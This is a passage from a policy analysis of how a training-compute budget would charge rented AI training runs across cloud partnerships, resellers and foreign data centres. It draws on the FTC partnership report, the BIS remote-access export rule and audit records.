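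*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, draws on internal documents obtained through the agency's power to demand them. It covers three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The report uses the term "circular spending" for the requirement that developers spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. According to public reports that the staff collected, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which had committed at least $4 billion to Amazon's cloud, while Google had invested $2.55 billion and Anthropic had committed at least $3 billion in return. One cloud company reasoned that it risked little, since it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if the developer failed.

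The companies sometimes present the investment and the cloud contract as separate deals. One company said publicly that different teams had negotiated them, but FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked. When Amazon announced a larger deal with Anthropic in April 2026, it also described its new investment as separate from Anthropic's spending commitment, although up to $20 billion of the investment depends on "certain commercial milestones".

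### The main partnerships in late 2026

Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake it valued at about $135 billion, according to eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract*. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019 and had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. The two companies loosened these ties on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms (Microsoft, 2026), OpenAI can offer its products through any cloud, though Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. The news aggregator Particle News puts the cap at $38 billion and OpenAI's commitment to buy Microsoft's computing at $250 billion, though neither figure appears in Microsoft's announcement.

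More is known about Anthropic's deals because it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. It must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036, and pay the difference if it uses less, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. It can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. It has also built the Rainier data-centre campus for Anthropic's models. Anthropic calls Amazon its primary training provider. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's Claude models and lets its own engineers build with them, but neither company's announcement mentions a right to the models' weights.

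In an amended filing in November, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after the share sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

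Amazon has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. GeekWire reports that Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI and agreed to a $100 billion cloud deal with it two months before the Anthropic announcement. Directions on Microsoft (2026) adds that OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips.

Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, but its main business is selling chips, not renting them out. Its annual report mentions an "AI research and deployment company" whose purchases of cloud services accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI. The money reaches Nvidia through the cloud companies that buy its chips. Nvidia would have a part in OpenAI's training if a regulator looked at who owned shares in OpenAI, but not if it looked at who operated the chips.

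### Three tests for combining two budgets

Suppose P owns 30% of A. Under the customer rule, A has used 12.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and P has used 5.0 × 10²⁵. The regulator could choose to combine their budgets only if P owns more than half of A. It could instead combine them whenever P controls A, whatever its stake. A third option is to keep the accounts separate but charge P for a share of A's training equal to its share of A's equity.

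| Test | A's account | P's account | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority ownership | 12.2 | 5.0 | A is over by 2.2 |
| Actual control, if P controls A | 17.2 (joint account) | 17.2 (joint account) | The pair is over by 7.2 |
| Actual control, if P does not control A | 12.2 | 5.0 | A is over by 2.2 |
| Equity share | 8.54 | 8.66 | Both pass |

Under the equity-share test, P's account is

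5.0 + 0.30 × 12.2 = 8.66

and A keeps the other 70% of its own training, or 8.54. A's remaining shareholders may be founders and pension funds that train no models, so their part stays with A.

Combining the budgets settles who is charged for the rented run, because A and P then share one account. But it also halves the total they may use, from 20 to 10, so they have a strong reason to appear independent.

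The majority test is the simplest to apply, and it would treat the partners in all the deals above as separate entities. But it would miss an investor that holds 49% of the shares and can choose most of the directors.

### Control without a majority

To judge actual control, a regulator would look at who appoints the developer's directors, whether the investor can veto its decisions, and how much it depends on the investor for chips. On the first two points, Anthropic looks independent of Amazon and Google. Their Anthropic shares carry economic rights but generally no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon has no board seat or observer. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic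 IPO*.

Cloud companies can also influence developers less formally. The FTC staff found that at least one partnership let a cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud. In 2024 Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board but continued to receive information from OpenAI. The staff noted that the partners used such rights to varying degrees, but did not decide whether any cloud company controlled its partner. Their evidence from the companies ends in September 2024.

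Dependence on one supplier is harder to assess. P could put great pressure on A by threatening to withdraw its chips during a run, even if P owned no shares. Anthropic owes Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the service, which suggests heavy dependence, but that is about a seventh of Anthropic's total compute commitments, which the blogger thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Dependence can also change quickly. A regulator might have combined OpenAI's and Microsoft's budgets in 2023, when Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but would have had less reason to do so after April 2026.

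If dependence and a minority stake were enough to make two companies one entity, the regulator would have to combine too many companies. Anthropic would share a compute budget with both Amazon and Google, so those two competitors would also share it. Amazon's investment in OpenAI could then add OpenAI and Microsoft. Five companies with separate budgets of 10 units each could train with 50 in total, but as one entity they would have only 10.

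A narrower test would avoid this. The regulator could ask whether P can make A start, stop or change a training run against A's wishes. A veto over A's research plans or the power to replace A's managers would count. A large cloud contract alone would not, and neither would funding that depends on revenue or computing capacity, since such funding gives A a reason to grow but leaves A to decide what to train.

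A company can keep its stake just below any published threshold. If the regulator presumed control at 25% of the shares, P could sell just over 5% of A and keep its contracts. P could also exchange voting shares for convertible notes, which would preserve much of its financial interest. Amazon's holding shows how far share ownership and financial interest can differ. Amazon would own 23.8% of Anthropic if it converted all its notes, but it chose not to waive a limit on its ownership, so its projected stake is 14.7%. Nothing suggests that Amazon made this choice because of compute rules.

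### Selling shares to spread the charge

The equity-share test has no such line, because each extra percentage point of ownership moves a little more of the charge to P. The GHG Protocol lets companies report emissions on a similar basis. For a compute budget, however, the test amounts to a split rule in which ownership sets the shares, so it raises A's ceiling in the same way. If companies with enough spare allowance own a fraction s of A, the ceiling is

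B ÷ (1 − s)

or 14.3 when P owns 30%. With budgets of 10 and enough room on their investors' accounts, Anthropic could reach about 14.0 through Amazon's and Google's combined 28.4%, and OpenAI about 13.7 through Microsoft's 27%. A developer without such investors would have to stop at 10.

A could bring its account down from 12.2 to 10 without a cloud company by selling just over 18% of its shares to an insurance company that trains no models. The insurer would have to pay for the shares, so the arrangement costs more than lending its name to a run. But A could make the sale more like a loan by offering non-voting shares and promising to buy them back at a fixed price.

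The charge also depends on when the regulator measures ownership. If the regulator looks only at who owns A on 31 December, P could buy its 30% on 1 December, take 3.66 of A's training onto its account, and sell the shares back in January. If the regulator instead used average ownership over the year, P would have owned 2.5% and its charge would be about 0.3. An average is harder to manipulate, but the regulator would need a record of every change in ownership.

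It would also need a definition of ownership. If A used 12.2 and P's position matched Amazon's, P's charge would be 1.8 if the regulator counted only issued shares and 2.9 if it included all the convertible notes. NDTV Profit gives Amazon's ownership limit as 12%, which is less than the projected 14.7%, so the limit is presumably calculated on a different basis. The reported amounts invested also differ. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon's quarterly report lists $18 billion invested in Anthropic, whereas Anthropic's filing gives $13 billion. For a private company, there may be no public ownership figure. In June 2026 Amazon still did not disclose its percentage stake in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

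The equity-share test would not be a good way to limit individual developers, even with perfect records. A shareholder entitled to 30% of A's profits can't necessarily use A's models or stop A's training. The test charges P for a financial interest and subtracts the same amount from A's account, even though A still has every model it trained.

### Rights to the models

A licence to A's models may give P more than its shares in A do. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032, so it presumably covers models OpenAI has yet to train. If the regulator treats a company promised the weights in advance as a customer for the training run, it might have to charge Microsoft for OpenAI's future training even if Microsoft sold all its shares.

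Suppose P has a similar licence to everything A trains. If the regulator charged both companies in full, P's account would be 5.0 + 12.2 = 17.2, the same as the joint account after a merger, and A's would still be 12.2. Both would be over their budgets. Charging both in full seems too harsh if P can only sell access to A's finished models through its cloud, since P's own laboratory gains little from that. It is easier to justify if P can train A's models further or use A's methods to build its own.

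The FTC staff found some evidence of the second kind of right. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology, in some cases with a right to test or commercialise it. At least one cloud company could obtain the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation". In its April 2026 announcement, Microsoft confirmed that it still has a licence but didn't say what it may do with the weights.

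A regulator would therefore have to read the contract and distinguish the right to sell a model from the right to build on it. It could charge P in full only for models that P has the right to build on. P could avoid the charge by giving up that right, and could still keep its shares and rent chips to A.

### Splitting a laboratory in two

A company can also gain a second compute budget by turning part of itself into a partner. Suppose P wants to train with 15 in its own laboratory but has a budget of 10. It moves half its researchers into a new company, L, and takes a 30% non-voting stake in exchange for chip time. P and L then train with 7.5 each, and both stay within budget. If P has a licence to build on L's models, its researchers lose very little.

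L would count as independent under the majority test, and might under the control test if P had really given up its power over L's managers. The equity-share test would charge P with 9.75 and L with 5.25, so both would still pass. Charging P in full for the models it is licensed to build on would bring its total to 15, but P could avoid this by replacing the licence with an informal exchange of results.

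A fixed date would be a firmer defence. The law could require companies that were one organisation on the day the government announced the budget to share one allowance for, say, five years. P and L would then be 5 over their joint limit. For companies that split later, the five years could start on the day they separate.

This would hardly affect ordinary investors, because the rule would not cover a startup that was never part of P. But it would put a genuine separation at a disadvantage, because if L's owners wanted to compete with P, they would have to share P's old budget while a new rival received 10. The rule would also have to distinguish a transfer of staff from a resignation. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and few people would say OpenAI split itself in two when they left. But P could encourage a similar departure and invest in the new company a year later.

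### Anti-avoidance clauses and their cost

The regulator could cover such cases with a general anti-avoidance clause, which would let it disregard any arrangement whose main purpose was to obtain a larger allowance. It could then treat P and L as one entity despite their separate boards, or ignore A's sale of shares to the insurer.

But nobody would know in advance exactly which deals the clause covered. Suppose P uses 9.0 for its own laboratory and wants to invest in D, a startup that needs 3.0. If the regulator later decided that P controlled D, together they would have used 12.0 against a single budget of 10. P might therefore refuse to invest, and D would lose an investor that could supply money and also chips, perhaps at a lower price than other customers pay. The FTC staff found that some of the discounts in the partnerships were significantly larger than certain publicly advertised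 ones.

The regulator could reduce the uncertainty by ruling on deals before they close, though D might have to wait months for its chips. It could also exempt small stakes, such as non-voting holdings below 10% with no veto and no right to build on the developer's models. P could then hold 9.9% of several developers, but the harm would be limited because each developer would still be charged in full for its own training and P could not direct it.

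### The argument for separate budgets

The developers and cloud companies describe themselves as independent businesses, and there is good evidence that they compete. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power and compete with it. If Google and Anthropic shared a training budget of 10 units, they would have an average of 5 each, while Meta could use 10 on its own.

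The developers could not easily avoid this by buying their own chips. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's capital spending was only $46 million in one quarter, which is tiny compared with the cost of the data centres it uses. If taking a cloud company's money meant losing a separate budget, a developer like OpenAI would have to find other investors willing to pay its cloud bills. Laboratories inside Google and Meta can use their parent companies' chips and cash.

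The FTC documents only partly support the companies' case. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, which suggests that it meant to become a rival. Elsewhere, a cloud company's executives agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer, so the partner was at least partly a substitute for an internal laboratory. A company that relies on a partner in this way may get the results of two budgets, while a company that does all its research internally gets the results of only one.

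A regulator would do better to start with separate accounts and charge A for the full 12.2, because neither a minority stake nor a large cloud contract is enough to show which kind of partnership it is dealing with. P's shares would then neither reduce A's account nor take away A's budget. The regulator would combine the accounts if P could direct A's training, and would charge P as well as A for models that P had a right to build on. As with large managed runs, both companies would have to file their agreements, including any vetoes. If the regulator later found a veto they had hidden, it could combine their accounts from the date of the agreement.

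## Reselling, intermediaries and foreign customers

In the examples so far, developer A has rented from the company that operates the chips. In practice, there is often a separate owner of the chips and one or more resellers between the operator and the developer. The operator and the resellers are then both customers and suppliers, so a budget that defines "customer" and "supplier" loosely may charge a company that had nothing to do with the training.

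### One run and three contracts

Suppose company K owns the 20,000 chips and leases them to cloud provider P. P operates the chips and rents the capacity to reseller M, which rents it to A for the 6.2 run (in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, as before). A still uses 6.0 on its own chips, P uses 5.0 for its own laboratory, and K and M train no models.

| Who is charged for the run | K | P | M | A | Total | Over the budget of 10 |
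| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The final customer | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 12.2 | 17.2 | A |
| Whoever rents from P | 0 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 17.2 | Nobody |
| The operator of the chips | 0 | 11.2 | 0 | 6.0 | 17.2 | P |
| Whoever rents to A | 0 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 17.2 | Nobody |
| The operator and the final customer | 0 | 11.2 | 0 | 12.2 | 23.4 | P and A |
| P, M and A in equal shares | 0 | 7.07 | 2.07 | 8.07 | 17.2 | Nobody |
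| The customer in every contract | 0 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 12.2 | 29.6 | P and A |

If the regulator charges whoever rents from P, or whoever rents to A, the run is charged to M's account. M has a budget of 10 that it would not otherwise use, so every account stays within budget even though A has trained with 12.2. A could order another run through a second reseller. Combining affiliates' accounts would not help, since M may be a genuine business with hundreds of clients and not an affiliate of A.

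Charging the customer in every contract counts the same run three times, because P is K's customer, M is P's and A is M's. The accounts then total 29.6 for 17.2 of real training, and each extra reseller would add another 6.2. Under this rule, M could pass on only 10 a year to all its clients combined. Dividing the run equally has the opposite problem, because each company's share shrinks as resellers join the chain. With three more resellers, six companies would divide the run, and A's account would fall from 8.07 to 7.03.

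The charge should therefore go to a company whose position doesn't change when someone adds a contract, which means the operator or the final customer. A rule that charges the customer would define the final customer as the last company in the chain, which rents the capacity for its own training or has a model trained for it.

However, P may know only M, and M may treat its client list as a trade secret. The default-charge rule, under which a run stays on the provider's account until a customer accepts it, could help if the regulator let the charge pass only from P to A, because otherwise M could accept the charge and keep it. With that restriction, P would want to rent only to resellers that identified their clients, since an unnamed client's training would use up P's own allowance.

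### The US rule on remote access

The US government has faced a similar problem with export controls. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In October 2023 it applied the controls to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), this was meant to stop companies from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

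*U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) cites the consultant Paul Triolo as saying that companies in Southeast Asia could still legally buy the chips and rent them to Chinese companies. Buying chips was harder for Chinese companies, even for data centres outside China. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned the applications without action.

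BIS's interim final rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision, 15 CFR 744.24, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies from the covered countries more than a set amount of computing capacity. Suppose P's data centre is in Malaysia, M is a Singapore reseller and A is a Chinese developer.

The rule measures capacity in total processing performance (TPP). BIS takes a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies it by the number of bits in each operation. From the H100's 8-bit speed, this gives

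1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The result is the same with 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes at half the speed. A licence is required when the combined TPP of all the chips involved, or "aggregate TPP", exceeds 12,000,000. According to National Law Review's calculations, 758 H100s would exceed this limit, as would five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, which contain 360 chips in total. A's 20,000 chips have a total TPP of about 317 million, about 26 times the limit.

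P could not avoid the rule by spreading A's work over several connected buildings, because the count covers "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system through physical or digital links.

M's place in the chain does not protect P either. The rule covers access that a data centre provides "to or for" a company from a covered country, including through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation that this includes a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in that training or provides models to such a company. The rule would still apply if A hired a Singapore developer to rent the chips and do the training.

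It would also apply if A were a Singapore company with an ultimate parent in China. The law firms describe this test differently. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) refers to companies "ultimately owned by" a company headquartered in a covered country. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies that individuals or entities in those countries own or control. A Singapore startup whose Chinese investor holds 30% and a veto has no Chinese parent in the ordinary sense, but it might fall within Jones Day's description. Holland & Knight thinks BIS's note on customer checks extends the idea of an ultimate parent to cover control as well as ownership.

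A needs no licence itself, because the duties fall on the companies that supply and hold the chips. An exporter must apply for a licence if it has "knowledge" of the intended use, which includes being aware that the use is highly probable. The exporter should obtain evidence of P's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls P's customers. If P cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the exporter has knowledge unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale.

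The duties continue after delivery. If P first used the chips for a Malaysian bank and later rented them to M for A's training, BIS would treat the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, and P would need authorisation even if another company had imported the chips. An exporter that sells chips without a licence must warn the buyer about this requirement. Data centres that were already providing significant capacity to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

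The rule exempts capacity that covered companies use exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in an app. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale notes that the exemption does not cover any system that generates new content.

### A limit on capacity

The 12 million line measures the speed of the chips available to covered companies, not the amount of training they carry out. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s could perform about

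758 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 0.96 × 10²⁵ FLOP

in a year, or about a tenth of A's budget. But a customer that rented 20,000 chips for one day would be far above the line after using only 0.07. One with 757 chips all year would stay below it while using nearly fourteen times as much.

The count also applies per data centre, not per customer. Fifteen Chinese companies that each rented 51 H100s in the same building would together exceed the threshold, although each could train with only about 0.06 in a year. Conversely, A could rent 757 chips in each of seven unlinked data centres and use about 6.7 in a year without exceeding it, if no other covered company used those sites.

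This would not help A train one large model. If A connected the seven sites to train it together, they would probably count as linked. If A instead carried the weights from site to site, only one site could work at a time, and the 6.2 run would take about six and a half years. A could still train many smaller models at all seven sites at once, but a yearly budget is supposed to count those too.

Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves covered customers from the rest. That could be a sensible way to comply with the export rule, but it would not change A's account under the customer rule.

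### How much capacity is rented abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that remote access supplied roughly a fifth of China's AI computing capacity in November 2026. Its April estimate, made before it built a new model of China's total supply, was more than a third. It now puts the share at a third for compute that can train the most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. It calls the figures "illustrative, not gospel".

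If 1.2 million H100s trained continuously for a year at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 1,500 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 150 times the budget in the example. Some of them also run finished models, so the actual total must be lower. But even a small fraction of that capacity would matter to a budget, and much of the capacity reaches its users through data centres outside both China and the United States.

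Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, account for roughly 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at data centres linked to Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk. Inspectors could start with those sites, though the percentage excludes any capacity that Epoch has not found.

Megaspeed shows how an intermediary can complicate the search. ChinaTalk reports that the company bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and at one point planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres. That is nearly seven times the threshold above which BIS told exporters in May 2025 to look more closely at a data centre. ChinaTalk cites the case as evidence that capacity already reaches Chinese companies through seemingly harmless intermediaries. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, but an investigation is not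 a finding that the company broke the law.

In such an arrangement, the chipmaker knows who bought the chips and the landlord knows how much electricity they use, but neither necessarily knows whose model is training on them. If a budget charged the company that bought the chips, it would charge the intermediary instead of the developer. If it charged the developer, the regulator would need the intermediary's records, which the parties would have the most reason to hide if the arrangement were unlawful.

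The recommender exemption may also exempt a lot of capacity. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-form video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance, which could plausibly say that it uses many of the chips to recommend videos. If it also used them to train a model that generates text, the exemption would not apply, but BIS would have to find out. A training budget would not need this exemption, because training a recommender system also counts as training.

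A much simpler gap concerns data centres inside the United States. The new rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so a Chinese company could apparently rent the same 20,000 chips in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under it. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. WilmerHale points out that the rule makes no exception for US companies that run data centres abroad, so an American cloud provider might need a licence to serve a customer from a data centre in Malaysia but not from one in Virginia.

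ChinaTalk estimates that the rule would delay China's growth in frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028 for every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute it stops. Stopping half would therefore cause a delay of a little over five months. The actual delay would depend largely on how many licences BIS grants and how much capacity goes through intermediaries it fails to identify. ChinaTalk also doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. The estimate covers only computing power, and Chinese developers could still gain ground by learning from other companies' models.

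### The government's authority over rentals

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule, because BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended export controls to cloud services, apparently because BIS thought it needed a change in the law. Congress has not passed the bill.

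In its announcement, BIS (2026) argues that the rule prevents companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. The agency wants protections against remote access to match those on physical shipments. That argument explains why the government wants the power but doesn't settle whether Congress has granted it.

A better defence of the rule is that it requires a licence for exporting or transferring chips, which BIS already regulates, and that renting matters because it determines what the chips will be used for. This argument works fairly well when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve A. It is harder to make when the chips stay in the same racks and only the tenant changes, which BIS also calls a transfer.

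BIS also says that some of these rentals were unlawful all along. The 2023 controls restrict exports "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a covered country. BIS says this always included exports to a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute. It advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access.

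Suppliers may already have been using a similar figure. Earlier in November, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Such a test would be useless for a budget, because A could rent 9,800 of P's 20,000 chips, or 49%, and train with about 3.0 in 90 days without being the main user.

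A legislature could avoid most of this dispute by stating in the budget law that rented training counts and giving the regulator power over the companies that provide it. The law should also apply only to runs after a fixed date, so that nobody learns years later that a rental should have been recorded on an account.

Another objection, a practical one, is that an exporter selling chips to K has no contract with A and may never have heard of M. It relies on K to get information from P, which in turn relies on M. WilmerHale notes that the rule requires companies to investigate more distant customers, since even a permitted customer may be training a model for somebody else.

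BIS puts the risk of missing information on the supplier. The exporter doesn't have to be certain who A is, but if the data centre refused to answer, the exporter can't sell the chips and later claim ignorance. This should discourage suppliers from ignoring an obvious gap, but it does less against a convincing lie. If M gives P a complete file that falsely identifies its client as a Singapore games studio, P can pass on the file and the exporter may have no reason to doubt it.

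Some details may change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster encourages the industry to comment on the 12 million threshold and how the rule counts linked data centres.

### Tracing a run to its last user

A compute budget could adopt the idea of training "to or for" a company. Under the customer rule, the regulator would then charge A whether it rented the chips itself, went through M or hired another developer to train the model. The budget should leave out BIS's extension to customers that merely provide models to a covered company, because that would count one run many times, as would charging every licensee.

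The ultimate-parent test would help the regulator find the right account, but BIS uses it for export licences, where it is enough to know that a customer has a Chinese parent. For a budget, the regulator must also add up what the parent's subsidiaries use, as with A and its shell companies, even if each subsidiary rents through a different reseller.

To do that sum, the regulator would need regular reports covering the whole chain. One possible model is in the remote-access rule, which has separate controls on chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent don't need a licence under these controls if the supplier reports each month. The supplier must list the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the quantity of chips and their TPP. A budget could require operators and resellers to file similar reports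 for training, giving FLOP instead of TPP.

If the law exempted small customers, such as those who trained with less than 0.02 in a year, counting linked sites together would also prevent M from splitting A's run among several connected buildings and reporting each part as a small job.

Finally, the budget could copy the presumption against a company that doesn't answer. If M would not say who was using the chips, the regulator would leave the run on P's account. Under the export rules, silence leads to a licence application, which BIS may approve or refuse. The charge to P's budget would be a definite 6.2, so P could work out before signing the contract whether it had room for the run.

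### Customers and data centres in other countries

Whom the regulator can act against depends on where both the customer and the chips are.

| Customer | Data centre | Whom the regulator can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic | Domestic | Both |
| Domestic | Foreign | The customer |
| Foreign | Domestic | The data centre's operator |
| Foreign | Foreign | Possibly the operator, if it needs chips that the regulator's country controls |

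A domestic developer that rents compute in Malaysia should be charged as if it had rented at home. The regulator can demand the developer's contracts and fine it for omitting one, even if the Malaysian operator refuses to cooperate. When a foreign customer rents chips located in the regulator's country, the regulator can make the operator withhold service until the customer opens an account.

The regulator could count training that foreign customers do at home by offering a full allowance of 10 only to those that report their worldwide training, and limiting the rest to the small-customer exemption. The regulator would have trouble checking the reports, but a customer that wanted to rent 20,000 chips would at least have to make a statement that other evidence could contradict.

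The remote-access rule mainly concerns foreign customers of foreign data centres, the hardest case for a budget. The United States can influence those operators because they want chips that it controls. It could use the same leverage for a budget by making chip sales conditional on operators reporting who trains on them. This would weaken the objection that a domestic budget cannot reach a foreign developer that trains abroad and sells nothing in the country.

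The leverage works best on an operator that expects to buy more chips. One that already has enough may accept losing future supplies, and one that uses Chinese chips was never subject to the condition. Triolo told Pak that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips and that China's chipmakers can't meet demand, but that this could begin to change in 2027. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, added that the US controls leave those chipmakers with the whole Chinese market. A condition on American chips would achieve less as Chinese chipmakers become able to supply more.

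If several countries adopted budgets, they would also have to agree on whom to charge. Suppose A's country uses the provider rule and P's country uses the customer rule, but each keeps accounts only for its own companies. A's country would assign the run to P, and P's country would assign it to A. Neither company has an account in the country assigning it the run, so neither country would count the 6.2. If the two countries swapped rules, A's country would charge A and P's country would charge P, so the run would be counted twice.

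An agreement could assign the charge to the customer's home country whenever that country had a budget, and require the host country to send that country the operator's report. If A's country had no budget, the host country would charge P. M could still try to present a customer from a country without a budget as one from a country with plenty of allowance left. The host country would therefore need A's acceptance, confirmed by A's regulator, before removing the run from P's account.

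## Whether records can show whose compute it was

The examples so far assume the regulator knows that the rented run used 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that A ordered it. A real regulator would have to establish both facts from the companies' records. Provider P can show how many chips A rented and for how long, but it normally can't see what the chips calculated. A can, but if the charge falls on A, it has a reason to understate the total.

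### What each company can show

Cloud providers keep records of their customers mainly to bill them and maintain the machines. Heim and colleagues found in six interviews with commercial providers that most already have the hardware data a regulator would want.

| Record | Who has it | Use in an audit | What it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract and bill | Both | Identifies the customer, the chips and the hours | Prices and the size of the project |
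| Power use and network traffic | P | Suggests whether the chips were busy and working on one job | When A trains, and roughly how |
| Counters on the chips | A, and P in some cases | Measures utilisation | How efficient A's software is |
| Training logs | A | Gives the purpose, length and restarts of the run | Model size, amount of data and failed experiments |
| Code, data and training settings | A | Little, for a budget | A's most valuable trade secrets |

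To decide whose run it was, an auditor needs the contract, the name of the final customer and any agreement about the weights. To measure the run, the auditor needs the chip-hours, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation. Neither task requires A's code or training data.

The purpose of a job is harder to establish. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet, so P could make an informed guess. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software distinguished AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. But the researchers mostly ran those jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. A could also disguise its run, though this would probably slow it down. If P's software mistook the run for use of a finished model, the whole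 6.2 would be missing from the accounts.

A's logs offer a separate check on the total. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, a model with 500 billion active parameters that trains on 20.7 trillion tokens uses

6 × 500 billion × 20.7 trillion ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An inspector could read the model's size and the amount of training data at A's office and give the regulator only their product. A rival who learned that product couldn't tell whether A had trained this model or one half the size on twice the data. Some chips also have a protected area that might eventually let A prove such facts without showing anyone its data, but Heim and colleagues say these methods still need testing in commercial use.

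The chip counters may give a higher total than the logs, because training software often repeats calculations to save memory. Casper and colleagues argue that leaving out repeated calculations would help developers game the count. If the chips in the example ran at 45% of peak speed including the repeats, the run would come to 7.0 instead of 6.2. The budget law has to specify one measure; otherwise A will use the lower one.

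### From a bill to a charge

P's bill of about $86 million covers 43.2 million chip-hours at $2 each. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the regulator can convert the bill into a charge:

charge = (bill ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3.6 × 10¹⁸ × u

Here u is the utilisation, which the bill doesn't show. It can decide whether a company has met its budget of 10.

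| Utilisation | Size of the run | A's account under the customer rule | P's account under the provider rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3.9 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 4.7 | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| 40% | 6.2 | 12.2 | 11.2 |
| 50% | 7.8 | 13.8 | 12.8 |

The bill is the same in every row. P passes under the provider rule if utilisation is below about 32%, while A passes under the customer rule only if utilisation is below about 26%.

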